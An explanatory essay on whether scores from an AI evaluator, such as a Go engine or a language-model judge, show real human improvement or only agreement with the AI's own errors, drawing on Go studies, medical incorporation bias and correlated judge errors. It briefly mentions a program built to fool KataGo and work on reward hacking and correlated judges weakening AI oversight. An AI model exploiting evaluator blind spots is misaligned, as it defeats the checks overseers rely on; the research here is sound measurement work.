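# Measuring human improvement with the AI that people learned from

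## Why researchers let an AI grade people who learned from it

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more territory than the other. For decades, Go programs played no better than amateurs. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one. In 2017, programs of similar design became free for anyone to use, and professionals began to study with them. Such a program, called an *engine*, plays the game and estimates each side's chance of winning from any position. A player who reviews a game with an engine sees several candidate moves at every turn, each with its estimated chance of winning, and can try other moves to see how the engine would respond.

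In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023) used Leela Zero, a free engine, to grade the first thirty moves of 24,973 professional games from 2015 to 2019. They scored each move by subtracting the player's chance of winning after the engine's best move from the chance after the move actually played. A player who always chose the engine's move would score zero, the highest possible score. After the first strong public engine came out in February 2017, the average shortfall from zero shrank by about 30%. Leela Zero was also one of the engines that the professionals, including the South Korean national team, had trained with.

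That overlap makes the rise hard to interpret. The professionals may now play better Go, or they may only play more like Leela Zero, which would also raise the scores Leela Zero gives them. The same doubt applies to any study, whether of Go players, doctors or forecasters, in which people have had some contact with an AI they could learn from (their *exposure*) and that AI or a closely related one then serves as the *evaluator*, the system whose output researchers use to score decisions. A rise in how closely people's decisions match the choices the evaluator ranks highest is *convergence*. Most readers of such a study want to know about *true quality*, which is how well the decisions serve their goal, such as winning the game or curing the patient. When does a higher score show a gain in true quality rather than only convergence?

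### What wins and ratings leave out

Researchers can measure a single player's improvement by wins instead of an engine's marks, but they can't measure a whole profession's that way, because every win by one professional is a loss by another. Even if all professionals had become far stronger between 2015 and 2019, they would still have won exactly half of their games against each other in both years.

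Elo ratings, the usual numbers for playing strength in chess and Go, have the same gap. Ben-Moshe and Genesove (2026), in *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes*, set out the arithmetic for chess. The system predicts player *i*'s score against player *j* from the difference between their ratings and nothing else:

$$q = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_i - R_j)/400}}$$

A lead of 200 points gives an expected score $q$ of about 0.76, whether the two players are rated 2400 and 2200 or 1800 and 1600. After the game, the player's rating changes by $K(S - q)$, where $S$ is the actual result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss, one half for a draw) and $K$ sets the size of the step. If everybody improves by the same amount, the results between any two players stay much the same, and so do the ratings. Ratings can therefore show that young players gained on old ones, or that one country pulled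 ahead of another, but they can't show a gain that everyone shares.

Chess results offer a little more evidence of improvement than Go results, since strong chess players draw with each other more often than weak ones do. Ben-Moshe and Genesove found that the share of draws rose by about four percentage points after a much improved free engine appeared in 2020, while the spread of ratings hardly changed. Go games almost never end in a draw, so they don't provide this evidence. Games against a fixed opponent would show whether Go players had improved, but the professionals of 2019 can't play those of 2015.

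Human experts could grade the moves instead. Before engines, professionals did something like this when they reviewed finished games together, though Choi and colleagues point out that they generally had no way to put numbers on a move. At one minute per move, a single expert would need about six years of full-time work to grade the 749,190 moves in Choi and colleagues' sample, which took the engine three months. Strong players also disagree about opening moves, so a careful study would need several graders for each one. Grading the best players in the world would also require someone better than they are, and no such human exists.

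Another weakness of a panel of professionals today is that its members would themselves have learned from engines. Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* describes professionals who train every day with KataGo, now the leading free engine. A panel that replaced the engine might therefore still favor many of the moves that the engine rates highly.

### The case for a superhuman grader

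Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, argued for the engine as a matter of principle. A program of merely human strength, in their view, has no authority over a professional's move, because it is no better than the professional. For the same reason it could not register an improvement among experts. A superhuman program can, since experts who improve close the distance to it. They called its decisions "an objective standard" and defined a measure, the Human-AI Gap, on that basis:

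$$\Delta = V(\text{position after the AI's move}) - V(\text{position after the human's move})$$

Here $V$ is the engine's estimate of the player's winning chance. A gap of zero means the human played the engine's move. The gap averaged about 3.5 percentage points across 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals.

The gap lets researchers compare moves from different positions, even when one player faced an easy choice and the other a very hard one, because it measures how far each move fell short of the best one available. It also separates a slight slip from a blunder, which a simple count of matching moves would treat alike. Researchers need only the record of a game to calculate it, so they can apply it to games played before engines existed.

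Chess researchers reason similarly. *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (2020) uses a "super engine" stronger than any human player as its benchmark, and treats the engine's assessment of a position as a stand-in for the odds of winning. Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024), in *Computers and chess masters*, describe engine choices as an "objective, context-independent benchmark". The common unit is centipawn loss, the value a move loses in hundredths of a pawn. *Accelerating Skill Assessment in Chess* (2026) uses it in players' ratings so that the ratings respond to single moves as well as to results.

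The argument rests on AI's strength at Go, which nobody doubts. In Korea JoongAng Daily's *Can't stop AI in Go*, Lee Sedol recalled losing to an AI even with a two-stone handicap (two extra stones placed before play begins). *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, became the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game, also with a two-stone handicap.

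### Stronger than people, and still wrong

An engine that beats everyone can still misjudge a particular position. Engines like Leela Zero learn to estimate the chance of winning from games they play against themselves, so a figure of 60 per cent describes how things tend to go when the engine plays both sides. Two humans in the same position may fare differently. Shin and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the exact meaning of "win probability" is subtle and that they use the term because Go players do. The estimate can also be badly wrong. The news report *Champion Model Is No Go* describes a program that researchers trained to defeat KataGo. The program's moves, which even a middling human player could counter, lead KataGo to rate the game as won too early.

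Both values of $V$ in the formula for the gap are the engine's own estimates. Suppose the engine overrates a certain corner move, and people have learned from it to play that move. The gap is zero when they play it, so a mistake they share with the engine, called a *shared error*, counts as perfect play. Someone who found the better move would lose marks. How much this matters depends on how often the evaluator is wrong in the situations where people have changed their behaviour. In Go that may be rare, because the engines are so far ahead of people. There is much less reason for confidence where an AI's lead over people is small or hasn't been measured.

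Shin and colleagues checked their measure against results and found that winners had smaller gaps than losers. This supports the measure less than it seems to, because an engine that evaluates openings poorly could pass the same test. If the engine correctly identifies the winner by the end of the game, its estimate of that player's chance of winning must have risen from around 50 per cent to 100. Apart from the engine's revisions of its own estimates, only the two players' gaps change that figure, so the loser's gaps must add up to about 50 points more than the winner's.

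Outside games, researchers usually have no engine to consult, so they often use a *model judge*, a language model that they ask to rate or compare pieces of work, such as essays or diagnoses. The worry is greater here because a Go engine's estimates are at least based on games with a definite winner, while a model judge's ratings are based on patterns in text and the feedback used to train it. Work with a certain layout or cautious phrase can therefore get a higher rating without anybody having decided that it should. People who work with the same model can pick up the same layout and phrase.

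An *independent ground truth* would resolve the doubt. This is a measure of true quality that the evaluator's opinion did not help to produce. It can be a laboratory test, the outcome of an election that somebody tried to predict, or the result of a Go game, though a Go result only compares players with each other.

### Copied answers, absorbed judgement, better decisions

A higher score after exposure to the AI can reflect copying. Lee Sedol has said that learning Go from AI feels like looking at the answer sheet (Asia Business Daily, *It Felt Like Playing Tennis Against a Wall*), and Digital Watch describes professionals who reproduce engine moves rather than develop a style of their own. Shin Jin-seo's moves match the AI's choices more than 37 per cent of the time. A copied move may well be the right one and help to win games, but only in positions the player has already met or ones very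 like them. A good memory is therefore some help in openings, which recur from game to game.

A player may also learn the engine's way of evaluating positions and apply it to positions new to both of them. This goes well beyond memorization, but the player also picks up the engine's errors, and the score counts those as gains. If the engine's judgement is mostly sound, the player's decisions do improve overall, but by less than the score suggests.

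Decisions count as better here if they improve results that can be measured without the AI evaluator. For example, a player would beat opponents they used to lose to, or a doctor's patients would recover more often. A person's higher score can reflect both better decisions and other changes, and you can't tell from the score how much each contributed.

Scientific American's *AI's Victories in Go Inspire Better Human Game Playing* reports that in later work Minkyu Shin and other colleagues estimated how much of the rise in Go professionals' marks could be explained by memorised sequences, and concluded that memory could not explain all of it. This is evidence against pure copying, but it can't separate sound judgement from borrowed mistakes, because an engine still marked the moves. Choi and colleagues found that after 2017 professionals more often played exactly the engine's first choice,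 which they take as confirmation that the improvement came from learning. This is good evidence of where the new moves came from, but it adds nothing to the engine's marks as evidence that the moves are better.

### With the AI at hand and without it

Studies of people and AI also differ in when they measure performance. Some measure *aided* performance, while people can consult the AI. Others measure *unaided* performance, after people have been exposed to the AI and can no longer consult it. The Go studies mostly measure unaided performance, since tournament rules forbid engines during play. Choi and colleagues rightly treat this as a strength of the setting, because any change in the moves came from a change in the players.

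Secretly using an engine could produce the same drop in a player's gap as a year of honest study. In September 2020 a 13-year-old professional secretly used an engine during an online tournament game, and she confessed two months later. Shin and colleagues found that her gap averaged 1.02 percentage points over the first fifty moves of that game, compared with 2.35 in her 51 other professional games. They present this as a validation of the measure, and it does show that the measure picks up engine moves, but nothing in the case suggests that she had become a better player.

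Bilalić and colleagues cover both kinds of study in their review of how AI affects human performance. They cite an experiment by Noy and Zhang in which professionals with access to ChatGPT finished their tasks in 40 per cent less time and produced work of 18 per cent higher quality, and soon afterwards they discuss Go players who had trained with engines. The ChatGPT experiment measures what people can do while using the tool, which may be what an employer cares about most, but not whether they would write any better without it the next day. Using a model to judge aided work adds a complication, because a model may have written some of the text being judged. A worker who has learned to write better can hand in the same page as one who pasted in a model's paragraph, so a study has to test them again without the AI to tell them apart.

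## When a teacher's score measures improvement and when it measures agreement

Testing people without the AI shows what they can do on their own. But if the same AI marks the test, it also gives them credit for any of its mistakes that they have picked up. Some simple algebra shows how large that credit can be. Write the evaluator's score for a decision as

$$S = Q + E$$

where $Q$ is the decision's true quality and $E$ is the evaluator's error, positive if it overrates the decision and negative if it underrates it. The change in people's average score after exposure is then

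$$\Delta S = \Delta Q + \Delta E$$

Learning from the evaluator can raise both terms: $Q$ when people take up its sound judgements, and $E$ when they take up its mistakes.

An evaluator that is merely harsh doesn't distort the measurement of improvement. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, write the scores of model judges in a similar form and separate two kinds of error: a constant that applies to every answer to a question, and an error that varies from answer to answer. The constant cancels when researchers compare answers to the same question. The varying error remains, and if all the judges share it, researchers can't detect it from the scores alone. If we add any amount to an answer's true quality and subtract the same amount from every judge's error, every score stays the same. The same scores could therefore come from people who improved or from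 people who only learned what the judges overrate.

### A doctor, an AI and two possible answers

Suppose a doctor looks at scans and decides whether each one shows a tumour. She is right with probability $p$. An AI is right with probability $q$, and their errors are independent, so she does no better or worse than usual on the scans that the AI misreads. Before she has learned anything from the AI, the two agree whenever both are right or both are wrong, which happens in a share

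$$g = pq + (1-p)(1-q)$$

of cases. Then she trains with the AI. When she later reads new scans without it, she gives the answer the AI would have given in a share $f$ of cases, and her old answer in the rest. If the AI marks her, her score rises from $g$ to $f + (1-f)g$. Her accuracy goes from $p$ to $fq + (1-f)p$. So

$$\text{measured gain} = f(1-g), \qquad \text{true gain} = f(q-p)$$

The table gives the results per 100 scans for a doctor who starts at 60 per cent accuracy ($p = 0.6$) and comes to follow the AI half the time ($f = 0.5$).

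| Accuracy of the AI ($q$) | Her mistakes that training corrects | Her right answers that training spoils | Measured gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 18 | 3 | 21 | 15 |
| 0.6 | 12 | 12 | 24 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 15 | 25 | −5 |

Following the AI changes her answer only where they disagreed. Some of those changes correct a mistake and others replace a right answer with a wrong one, but every change raises her score when the AI grades her, because she now agrees with it. The measured gain is therefore the sum of the two middle columns, while the true gain is the difference between them. The measured gain is too high by twice the number of right answers she lost, or $2fp(1-q)$.

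The measured gain barely depends on how accurate the AI is, and a worse AI produces a slightly larger gain. The doctor starts out right more often than not, so a worse AI disagrees with her more often, which leaves more of her answers to change. Readers can't tell from a 24-point rise in her score alone whether she became a better doctor. Researchers have to show separately that the AI was better than she was on the same kind of scan.

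The example assumes that the doctor follows the AI blindly, switching to its answer as often when it is wrong as when it is right. A doctor who can tell good advice from bad will do better. If she and the AI are equally accurate and disagree on 48 scans in every 100, each is right on 24 of those. If she switches to the AI's answer on 18 of the scans where it is right and only 6 where it is wrong, her accuracy rises by 12 points. Her score when the AI marks her rises by 24 points, but so would the score of a blind follower who switched on 24 scans and became no more accurate. So people can learn from a teacher no more accurate than they are, but the teacher's marks can't show that they have.

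### Bringing in a second evaluator

Now let another AI, which the doctor has never learned from, mark the same scans. It is right with probability $r$, and its errors are independent both of hers and of the teacher's. The gain it measures is

$$(2r-1)\,f(q-p)$$

which is the true gain on a smaller scale. A second evaluator that is right 80 per cent of the time shows 60 per cent of the true gain, so it reports 9 points instead of 15, and −3 instead of −5. The sign is correct as long as the second evaluator beats a coin toss, and it can be a good deal weaker than the AI that did the teaching. The cost is a larger study. An effect 60 per cent as large takes almost three times as many cases to detect.

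Researchers who know $r$ can divide by $2r-1$ to recover the true gain. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) similarly corrects for imperfect model judges by including in the estimate how often a judge passes good and bad answers. But if the judge is also the teacher, this kind of correction can increase the error. With $q = 0.9$, the AI passes 10 per cent of the doctor's wrong answers before she trains with it and 28 per cent afterwards, because many of her remaining mistakes are now ones the AI also makes. Dividing the measured gain of 21 points by 0.8 gives 26, which is further from the true gain of 15.

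The second evaluator's value depends on independence, and two language models trained on much the same text by much the same methods may well misread the same cases. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, set out how often two evaluators go wrong together. For evaluators that are right with probabilities $q$ and $r$, the formula becomes

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = (1-q)(1-r) + \rho\sqrt{q(1-q)\,r(1-r)}$$

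The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the extra overlap if the errors have correlation $\rho$. In the doctor's case, that correlation adds $2f\rho\sqrt{q(1-q)r(1-r)}$ to the gain measured with the second evaluator, because it marks as correct some of the mistakes she learned from the teacher. The last column below uses a correlation of 0.39 and a second evaluator that is right 80 per cent of the time.

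| Accuracy of the AI teacher | True gain | Teacher's marking | Second evaluator, independent errors | Second evaluator, correlated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 15 | 21 | 9 | 14 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 24 | 0 | 8 |
| 0.5 | −5 | 25 | −3 | 5 |

In the bottom row the doctor has got worse, and both evaluators report that she has improved.

The figure of 0.39 comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, who asked nine language models from seven families to decide how pairs of sentences relate, for instance whether one follows from the other. Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item. By a standard formula, $k$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\rho$ carry as much information as

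$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones, which for these nine comes to about 2.2. Some of the "errors" may really be the human majority's, since people often disagree about such sentences, and that would make the models look more alike in their mistakes than they are. But Kohli got nearly the same number of effective votes on a different task, in which the models chose the better of two answers.

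Adding judges makes a panel look more reliable than it is, because averaging their marks reduces random noise but leaves whatever bias they share. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives an example with twelve judges whose biases correlate at 0.9. Averaging their marks cuts the noise to 29 per cent of a single judge's, but reduces bias only about as much as averaging 1.1 independent judges would.

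Choosing a model from another company helps less than one might expect. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models on multiple-choice questions. On one large set, when two models were both wrong, they had picked the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the third expected from random choice among the wrong answers. Part of the excess may just mean that some wrong answers are more tempting than others, but shared errors make a second evaluator less useful whatever their cause. The more accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend. Using one method of reading the models' judgements, Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation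 between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent, because it also depends on each model's accuracy.

Using a judge that works by a different method may reduce shared errors more than using one from a different maker, though the evidence is mixed. A comparison in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) found that language models sorting documents into categories tended to misclassify the same ones. RoBERTa, an older and smaller model, appeared to rely more on the training examples and less on prior assumptions to draw its category boundaries. But *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and another kind of automated judge.

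*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) includes an example of how a shared error can arise. Four models from different families were unanimously wrong on 6 of 198 hard science questions. On one of them, all four gave an energy per mole, as chemists usually do, while the answer key gave the same quantity per gram. Whether that is a mistake is debatable, but a student who had learned chemistry from any one of the models would probably have answered the same way, and the other three would have marked her answer correct.

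### The same problem in medicine, hiring and schools

Medical researchers call a closely related problem *incorporation bias*. They measure a diagnostic test's accuracy by comparing its results with a *reference standard*, the best available verdict on whether each patient has the disease. The comparison is biased if the test's own result helps to decide that verdict. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (Pavlou, Kurtz and Song, 2021) describes a study of X-rays and CT scans for detecting faulty shunts, the tubes that drain fluid from around the brain. The reference standard was the neurosurgeons' decision to operate, which they made after looking at the same images. Pavlou and colleagues think this was reasonable because no independent standard existed, but it probably made the scans look more sensitive than they were.

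Incorporation bias raises apparent accuracy, but nobody knows precisely by how much. Pavlou and colleagues cite an analysis by Rutjes and others in which studies with the flaw had a diagnostic odds ratio (a summary measure of accuracy) 1.4 times that of studies without it. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.7 to 2.8, so the data are compatible with no effect or with a large one.

The bias can also distort a comparison between two tests. *Early-Onset Neonatal Sepsis*, a review of research on procalcitonin, a blood marker for serious infection in newborns, found that in 10 of 18 studies the test procalcitonin was compared with was part of the reference standard. In simulations, *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* found that an imperfect standard strongly biased the difference between two tests only if one test's errors correlated strongly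 with the standard's and the other's did not. When an AI supplies the standard, comparing people before and after exposure to that AI is much like comparing two such tests.

Personnel psychologists have a similar worry about hiring tests. They check a test by comparing applicants' scores with a later measure of job performance, called the *criterion*, which is often a supervisor's rating. *Criterion Theory and Development* (2024), from SIOP, the professional society for workplace psychology, describes a supervisor who learns that an employee got a top score on a reasoning test and then rates that employee's decisions more highly because of it. This is *criterion contamination*, and it makes the test seem to predict performance when the test scores have partly shaped the ratings. In *Potential Sources of Criterion Bias in Supervisor Ratings Used for Test Validation*, Lefkowitz and Battista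 (1995) found that supervisors' ratings were also very strongly associated with how much they liked their subordinates, apart from any effect of ability.

The closest parallel comes from schools. A new teaching programme often comes with its own test, or its developers write one for the evaluation, and the pupils in the programme have practised what that test covers while the comparison group hasn't. Slavin and Madden (2011), in *Measures Inherent to Treatments in Program Effectiveness Reviews*, collected studies that had used such tests and compared them with results on tests of material that both groups had been taught. They give the differences in standard deviations:

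| Subject | Studies using programme-tied tests | Average effect on programme-tied tests | Average effect on independent tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 7 | +0.45 | −0.03 |
| Beginning reading | 10 | +0.51 | +0.06 |

The programmes had almost no effect on scores in the independent tests. The sets of studies are small, and some studies used only one kind of test, but the gap is almost the same among the studies that used both.

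One reading study in the collection shows that a tied test isn't necessarily bad. Young children used a program called Daisy Quest to practise hearing the separate sounds in words. They scored 0.85 standard deviations higher on that skill than children who had not been taught it, and 0.46 lower on the same measures than children who had learned it from a teacher. The children who used the program did learn something, but the first comparison shows only that teaching a skill works better than not teaching it.

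Later studies still find a gap, but a smaller one. Gilbert and Soland (2026), in *Mechanisms of Effect Size Differences Between Researcher Developed and Independently Developed Outcomes*, analysed 54 effects from 32 randomised trials. Effects were 0.14 standard deviations larger on tests the researchers had written themselves than on independent tests. Most of that comparison is between different studies, which may differ in other ways. Wolf and Harbatkin (2023) put the gap within the same study at 0.24 to 0.32, and concluded that the two kinds of test measure things that overlap only a little.

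Gilbert and Soland point out that independent tests may barely cover what a programme set out to teach, and so miss a real benefit. The same could happen with people who learn from an AI. A doctor who gets better at spotting one rare disease may show no improvement in her patients' overall survival.

### When people are rewarded for the score

The example so far assumes that the doctor wants to read scans correctly. If her pay depends on the AI's marks, she has a reason to give the AI's answer even when she is fairly sure it is wrong. If she always does this, she gets full marks however accurate the AI is. With an AI that is right half the time, her score rises by 50 points while her accuracy falls by 10 points.

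This is an instance of *Goodhart's law*, the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. It applies even when nobody cheats. Someone who drafts ten versions of a report, asks a model judge to rate them and submits the top-rated one is selecting partly for quality and partly for the judge's errors. Afrin and Shihab show that the expected amount by which the judge overrates the chosen version grows at most in proportion to the square root of the logarithm of the number of versions, so the upper limit is about 1.7 times as high for a thousand versions as for ten. Their result assumes that extreme errors are rare, so a judge with one large loophole could overrate the chosen version by more.

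Slavin and Madden warned that if official ratings of teaching programmes came to matter, developers would increasingly commission studies that used tests tied to their own programmes, because those tests produce large effects. A company that sells an AI tutor has a similar reason to have the tutor grade the students it taught.

### What different checks can rule out

The simplest check is to exclude copied answers, either by setting aside every decision that exactly matches the AI's or by testing people only on cases they never studied with it. New cases rule out memory for particular answers, but people may still repeat errors they absorbed from the AI. The doctor in the example reads only new scans after her training, and every distortion in the tables is still there. Setting aside exact matches also discards good decisions along with copied ones, and the remaining cases may be unusually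 hard.

A second evaluator can expose faults peculiar to the teacher. If the teacher's marks rise steeply while a competent second evaluator's marks stay flat, the gain was probably mostly agreement with the teacher. If both rise, people may have improved, or the two evaluators may share an error. Gorbett and colleagues describe a way to catch some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They give two models a claim and its opposite, such as that sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two and that it is larger. If both models accept both claims, they have certainly made the same mistake. But the method can't catch two models that both accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers are consistent.

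Using a stronger evaluator limits how much of a measured gain can be false. When there are only two possible answers, an evaluator that is wrong on 2 per cent of cases can overstate a gain by at most 4 percentage points, because a learner who switches from the right answer to the wrong one on all those cases gains 2 points in the score and loses 2 in true accuracy. A measured gain of 24 points would then include at least 20 points of real improvement. The same holds when the strong evaluator is the teacher, which is the best reason to trust superhuman engines as graders. But researchers still have to establish the error rate for the cases in the study, and they can't do that from an engine's record of wins.

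A single stronger judge can't establish its own accuracy either. Afrin and Shihab show that when researchers treat its marks as the truth, its random errors look exactly like an error that all the weaker judges share. They suggest using two standards that work in different ways, such as an exact checking program and a separate judge. Kim and colleagues found that model judges gave too much credit to models weaker than themselves and too little to stronger ones, because a judge that has the wrong answer marks the right one as a mistake. This is a further problem when the people being assessed might be better than the evaluator.

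Outcomes can rule out agreement as the explanation for a gain if they are an independent ground truth. A surgeon's decision made after reading the AI's report is not independent. Showing that the AI caused the improvement also requires a comparison group. Outcomes are often slow and expensive to collect, so researchers may hope to collect only a few and use a model judge for everything else. For judges of AI models, Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that no correction can cut the amount of ground truth required by more than half when the judge is no more capable than the model it assesses.

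Researchers can also use outcomes to distinguish a move towards the AI from a move towards the truth. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) examined 179 questions on the forecasting site Metaculus that were open both before and after ChatGPT launched. The crowd's forecasts shifted towards the answers that language models later gave. Once the study accounted for the actual outcomes, the remaining shift towards the models was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. But the study had only about a 23 per cent chance of detecting a shift of the size it estimated, so it does not settle whether the models influenced the crowd.

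## Professional games scored by an engine, before and after players trained with engines

Professional Go suits a before-and-after comparison unusually well. Databases hold the moves of tens of thousands of games, and professionals had no engine stronger than themselves to study with until 2017, so researchers can use one engine to grade games from before and after that date. The studies below mostly use Leela Zero or KataGo, and professionals train with both.

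### From a move to a mark

In an invented example, Black is about to play the 25th move. The engine searches ahead and chooses a move in the top right corner, which it estimates would give Black a 54 per cent chance of winning. The professional played on the left side instead, and the engine's estimate after that move is 51.5 per cent. By the engine's estimates, the professional's move was 2.5 percentage points worse than its own.

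Three studies use this difference. It is the Human-AI Gap of Shin and colleagues, while Choi and colleagues put a minus sign in front of it and call it move quality. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, subtract it from 100 and call the result the Decision Quality Index:

$$\text{Decision Quality Index} = 100 - \text{Human-AI Gap} = 100 - 2.5 = 97.5$$

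A one-point gain means the same thing in all three studies. They differ in the engine, the players and the part of the game they cover.

In Shin and colleagues' Korean games, half of all moves lost less than 1.7 points, but a minority lost far more and raised the average to 3.5. A player can therefore lower their average loss by choosing slightly better moves throughout or by making fewer large mistakes.

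The engine's settings also affect its accuracy. Leela Zero evaluated positions under the Chinese rule for compensating the player who moves second, while the Korean professionals played under other rules. This makes its estimates inaccurate near the end of a game. Shin and colleagues left out every move after the 150th when they compared winners with losers.

### Korean professionals from 2014 to 2020

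Shin and colleagues used Leela Zero to grade the moves of 357 Korean professionals between January 2014 and March 2020. From March 2016 players could look at AlphaGo's games, including 50 that it played against itself, but they had to work out why it had chosen its moves. From October 2017 they could install Leela Zero and test their own ideas against its estimates. The average gap between their moves and Leela Zero's barely changed while players had only AlphaGo's games, and it dropped markedly once they had Leela Zero. Almost all of the drop was in the first 50 moves. The gap did not clearly change between moves 51 and 140, which include the widest gaps and so the most room for improvement.

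Shin and colleagues conclude that people learn more from an AI's reasoning than from its moves alone. That may be right, but the amount of exposure also differed, since players had a limited number of AlphaGo games to study and could consult Leela Zero about any position as often as they liked. The timing also fits convergence, in which players' moves become more like the program's, because scores started to rise when players gained access to the same program that the researchers later used to grade them.

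Military service provides a comparison group. South Korean men must serve for 18 to 24 months before they turn 29. While serving, players can enter about one tournament a month and have neither the time nor the computers to study with engines. Shin and colleagues compared players who were serving when the engines came out with players who were not. After October 2017, the gap fell by 0.28 points more among players with access than among those without (standard error 0.09). In the years before AlphaGo, service had made no detectable difference. This is good evidence that access to engines caused the rise in scores. It doesn't show whether the moves were better, since players with access could pick up Leela Zero's mistakes as well as its insights.

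### When the same number means cheating

In Shin and colleagues' data, the 13-year-old who secretly used an engine in one game had a smaller average gap there mainly because she made almost no large mistakes. Her median gap was only slightly smaller, at 0.60 points compared with 0.75 in her other games, but the variance of her gaps was 4.5 instead of 18.5.

Honest study with an engine shows up in game records in a similar way. In *How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?*, an early draft of their journal article, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2021) counted a move as an error if the player's chance of winning dropped by ten percentage points or more from the player's previous move. Once professionals could train with an engine, they made 0.15 to 0.50 fewer errors per game, and the worst mistake of a game became 4 to 7 percentage points smaller.

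Shin and colleagues describe learning as a positive form of adaptation to AI and cheating as a negative one. "Adaptation" fits what the gap measures, which is how close a player came to the engine. To tell learning from cheating, researchers need to know whether the move came from memory and judgement or from a screen, and they know that only from the tournament's rules or, in this case, from a confession. A small gap therefore does not prove fraud, and it will become weaker evidence of fraud as honest players learn more from engines.

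Undetected cheating could also affect the records of 2020 and 2021, when the pandemic moved more games online, but it can't explain a rise that began in 2017.

### Seventy-one years of openings

In their 2023 study, Shin and colleagues used KataGo to evaluate more than 5.8 million moves played from 1950 to 2021. They included only the first sixty moves of each game because the earlier work had found that learning was concentrated there. They calculated each player's median Decision Quality Index for each year, then estimated how it changed over time within individual players.

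The index stayed comparatively flat for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017. Shin and colleagues had expected more improvement in the earlier decades. Professional openings may have failed to improve because nobody had a reliable way to find out which ideas were wrong. Or players may have improved in ways that KataGo's estimates don't capture, such as steering the game into positions that human opponents handle badly. KataGo learned by playing itself, so its estimates don't account for which positions humans find difficult.

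The study also looked at novelty. In each game the researchers found the first move that produced a sequence never seen before in the database. They then asked whether such moves had improved more than others:

$$\text{Index} = \beta_1\,\text{After} + \beta_2\,\text{Novel} + \beta_3\,(\text{After}\times\text{Novel}) + \text{controls}$$

*After* is 1 for games played after superhuman AI arrived and 0 for earlier ones. *Novel* is 1 for the move that makes the sequence new. The controls account for differences between players and between stages of the game. The estimates were $\beta_1 = 0.60$, $\beta_2 = -0.61$ and $\beta_3 = 0.52$. They give the following values, in points relative to an ordinary move in the earlier period:

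| | Before superhuman AI | After superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary moves | 0 | +0.60 |
| First new move of the game | −0.61 | +0.50 |

New moves used to score clearly worse than ordinary ones, and now they score almost as well. The phrase "by increasing novelty" in the paper's title suggests a larger role for novelty than this result shows. A game has only one first new move, so although that move improved more than the others, it accounts for only about 3 per cent of the rise over sixty moves. An early departure from known play might lead to better moves later, but this regression doesn't test that, and Shin and colleagues leave the causal question to future research.

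The narrowing may also simply reflect players copying engines. If new moves came from human invention before 2016 and from engines afterwards, an engine would rate the later ones higher. Shin and colleagues tested whether players had just memorised engine moves.

### Testing for memorised moves

They first dropped every move that matched KataGo's choice, about 40 per cent of the total. The index rose by a similar amount on the remaining moves, where players who had only memorised the best moves should have shown no improvement. This is fairly strong evidence that the improvement did not come only from copying KataGo's first choices, but the remaining moves may still include memorised ones. Engines display several candidates at once, and Leela Zero's first choice may be KataGo's second.

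Another test used moves 21 to 50. More than half of the first new moves come before move 10, and by move 21 about 99 per cent of games differ from every earlier game. Players cannot have memorised the right reply to a position that has never occurred, yet the index also rose for these later moves. However, a new game can still contain familiar sequences. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) gives two games, from 1916 and 2017, that diverge at the fourth move. The same five-move sequence then appears in the top left corner of both, starting at move 8 in one and move 10 in the other. A player could learn such a sequence from an engine and use it in hundreds of games that all count as new.

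The researchers also looked at how players replied when an opponent departed from a line both had memorised, which forced them to think. The index for these replies rose as well, so memorising only the main line cannot explain the rise. The result is weaker evidence against memorisation by players who also studied how to answer an opponent's mistakes. Engines make such study easy because they show the best answer to any move the user tries.

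The researchers ran two further tests of novelty. In the first, they counted only new moves that KataGo would not have chosen, and games still left known sequences earlier than before. In the second, they generated 600,000 moves from games an engine played against itself and added them to the database, dated just before superhuman AI arrived, so that a human move repeating one of these sequences no longer counted as new. The trend hardly changed. But 600,000 moves make only about 10,000 openings of sixty moves, and according to Beheim the first seven moves alone allow more than 94 quadrillion possibilities. Professionals may have memorised lines that the engine did not play in those games.

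Together, the tests make pure copying an unlikely explanation, because copying could pass each test only in a different way, and players would have had to copy in all of those ways. The tests do much less to rule out borrowed judgement. Suppose engines overrate a certain kind of invasion and a player has learned from them to like it. She plays one at move 35, in a position nobody has seen before, just after a surprising move by her opponent, and at a point that is KataGo's second choice. Her move passes every memorisation test that applies to move quality, but KataGo's estimate for it is still too high.

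### More of the engine's first choices

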